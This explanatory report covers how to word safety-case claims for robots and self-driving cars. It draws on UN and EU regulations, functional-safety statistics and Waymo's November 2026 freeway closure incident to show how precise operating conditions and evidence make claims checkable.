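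- Top claim: the robot is acceptable for docking in Warehouse A under the stated conditions.
    - It docks on time. Evidence: the 300 trips.
    - It is unlikely to injure anyone. Evidence: the speed limit, contact-force measurements and bumper tests.
    - The operator will learn when the conditions no longer hold. Evidence: the fault tests and alarm records.
    - No update takes effect until someone has repeated the tests it could affect. Evidence: the release procedure and its records.

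*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer form called Assurance 2.0, which names the steps of an argument. Replacing "always reaches the dock" with a more specific statement is "concretion", and getting from 300 successes to 99% is "calculation". Assurance 2.0 also requires the writer to record "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. One defeater here is that every test trip was in daylight. The maker can run trips at night, limit the claim to daytime, or state that it accepts the remaining risk.

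Evidence that looks independent of the robot may share a weakness with it. Suppose the robot's lane camera decides both when the robot should stop and whether a test trip stayed in the lane. If the camera is badly aligned, the robot will leave its lane, but the log will record that it stayed in. A second camera on the wall would fix this at little cost.

A top claim can also mislead when someone quotes it alone. The top claim in the safety case by Yu and colleagues is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Notes attached to the claim state that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator, that its sensor is a camera, and that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Without the first note, a reader could think the claim is about real streets. Putting "in the CARLA simulator" in the claim itself would be safer.

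### What the rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves, at least under some conditions. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, makers must provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", a much weaker requirement than certainty. Before the vote, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explained that the drafts required the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to have a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence.

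The maker first has to define the operating conditions, including the type of road, speed, weather and area. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* notes that the system may be active only within those conditions. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

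The forum voted on two matching sets of rules. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognize each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says that members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating such a regulation into their national rules, but can decline if they explain why in writing.

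As of early December 2026, the UN Regulation was not yet in force. Countries have six months to object from the date of the formal notice, 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of the 62 members, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. A UN official also told the news agency AFP that it would take effect in January 2027, while UN News (2026) expected this about a month after the vote.

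*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended) sets European Union rules for approving driverless vehicles on set routes, in set areas and in car parks. It defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote to the 2022 text suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though makers may use other measures if they can justify them. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles. A maker that relied only on road records would need about 900 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet the target.

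Some of the European requirements are good examples of careful wording. In towns and on rural roads, a vehicle traveling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in clear view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must instead reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. An inspector can test both requirements on a track, and neither guarantees that the vehicle will never hit anyone.

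Functional safety standards, which cover the electronics that keep a machine safe, set the targets closest to the probabilities in this reference. The general standard, IEC 61508, sets four levels for safety functions in frequent or continuous use. The last column shows how long a single unit would have to run without a dangerous failure to support each level's target with 95% confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free running time needed |
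| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Engineers therefore usually calculate these rates from the known failure rates of parts. The calculation covers random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks, but not bad decisions by a learned policy that is running correctly. The car industry's version, ISO 26262, has the same gap. Chen and colleagues explain that a companion standard, SOTIF, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't see well enough. A robot's bumper circuit can meet level 3 while the policy that steers the robot has no comparable figure.

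The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most industrial robots. If a machine's behavior changes as it learns, the maker's risk assessment must include behavior that could develop after sale, and the control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. The design therefore has to include a statement of the machine's operating conditions.

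China's first national standards for humanoid robots, in force from April 2027, set minimum grasp success rates of 90% and 85%. The strength of this guarantee depends on the number of trials. If a test required nine successes in ten grasps, a robot with a true success rate of 80% would pass it 38% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90% takes 29 successes in a row, and showing that it is at least 85% takes 19. A grasp success rate also doesn't measure where dropped objects land.

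Cutting the power is the usual emergency response for an industrial robot, but it makes a humanoid fall over. An international standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, is due around 2028. Until then, each maker has to decide what its robot should do when an assumption fails, and show that a person standing next to it would be safe.

### Driverless cars in a closed freeway

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Fortune reported that one car tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, and that Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. The cars continued to operate on city streets.

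The failed assumption was probably that a car would recognize a closed road and stay out of it. If the operating conditions included road closures, the cars drove badly in a situation they were supposed to handle. Otherwise, they failed to notice that they had reached the limit of those conditions. An engineer would have to fix different things in each case.

Waymo's crash record could not have revealed this problem, because a car that drives through a closure without hitting anything doesn't add to the count of injury crashes. If the car reached its destination, the trip would count as an "unsafe success".

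A well-worded claim about freeway driving would have included something like this:

> The claim applies only on freeways that are open to traffic. The company loads planned closures into the cars' maps before the closures begin. Each car also detects cones, barriers and police vehicles that block the road at least 200 meters before reaching them. It then takes the last open exit or stops on the shoulder, and the rest of the fleet avoids that stretch until a person has checked it.

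A reviewer can check the distance. A car traveling at 65 miles per hour needs about 140 meters to stop with firm but not emergency braking, so 200 meters leaves it two seconds to react. The reviewer would also ask how many closures the company had tested. Recognizing 300 staged closures without a miss would support a detection rate of 99%. At that rate, a fleet that came across 1,000 closures a month might still enter up to ten of them.

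The claim needs its last part because cars in a fleet run the same software. If each car has a 1% chance of missing a closure, the chance that two cars miss the same one could be close to 1%, rather than 1 in 10,000, because whatever confused the first car is likely to confuse the second. An engineer should expect such a fault to send several cars into the same closure, unless something stops the fleet after the first mistake.

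California's ban covers far more than closed freeways, but a narrower rule would have been hard to rely on. Allowing cars on freeways "except where closed" would have depended on their ability to recognize closures, which was in doubt. A car can determine from its map that it is on a freeway, so the cars could reliably follow a ban on all freeways.

Regulators had already started to discuss the subject. A month earlier, NHTSA had sent the UN's working group on automated driving a document whose potential chapters include work zones and interactions with emergency responders (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

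### Unreadable claims and ready-made excuses

The checkable version of the docking claim is more than 100 words, and a real safety case can run to hundreds of pages. Chen and colleagues say that as these cases grow, people from different disciplines often struggle to follow the logic or judge the remaining risk.

The worse possibility is that companies use the qualifications as excuses. After any accident, a company could point to something its claim didn't cover, such as a damp floor or an unusual truck, and say that the claim was never wrong. Consumer Reports (2026) warned that without independent review, a safety case under the draft UN rules could become "a documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It also asked how anyone would measure whether a system is equivalent to a "competent and careful" driver.

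Length is the easier problem to solve. The maker can publish a short version that is still true:

> In normal conditions in this warehouse, the robot docks within 30 seconds at least 99 times in 100. If it detects a problem, it stops and calls for help.

The full version of the claim is for the people who have to check it. The short version must not guarantee more than the full one, so neither should include the word "always".

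If a claim excuses failures outside certain conditions, the maker should write those conditions down before the robot starts work, and the robot or its operator should be able to check them at the time. "Dry floor" is acceptable if someone inspects the floor, but "no unusual circumstances" is unacceptable because nobody can apply it until after the accident. If the robot keeps going when a condition has failed, that should count as a failure of the system, since the claim included a promise to stop.

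The maker should also report how often the conditions hold. If the robot succeeds on 99% of trips within its conditions but only 70% of requested trips meet them, the claim covers about 69 successful trips in every 100 requests. Adding exclusions would lower that number. Consumer Reports asks for similar information about driverless cars: whether a car was outside its operating conditions in an incident, whether it asked a person to intervene, whether it had remote help, and how many miles the fleet drove.

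These rules can't account for a danger that nobody has thought of. A stairwell missing from the model will also be missing from the list of exclusions. But if a robot falls down that stairwell, a precise claim lets an investigator identify which sentence was false, and the maker can't argue that "reliably" never meant every time.
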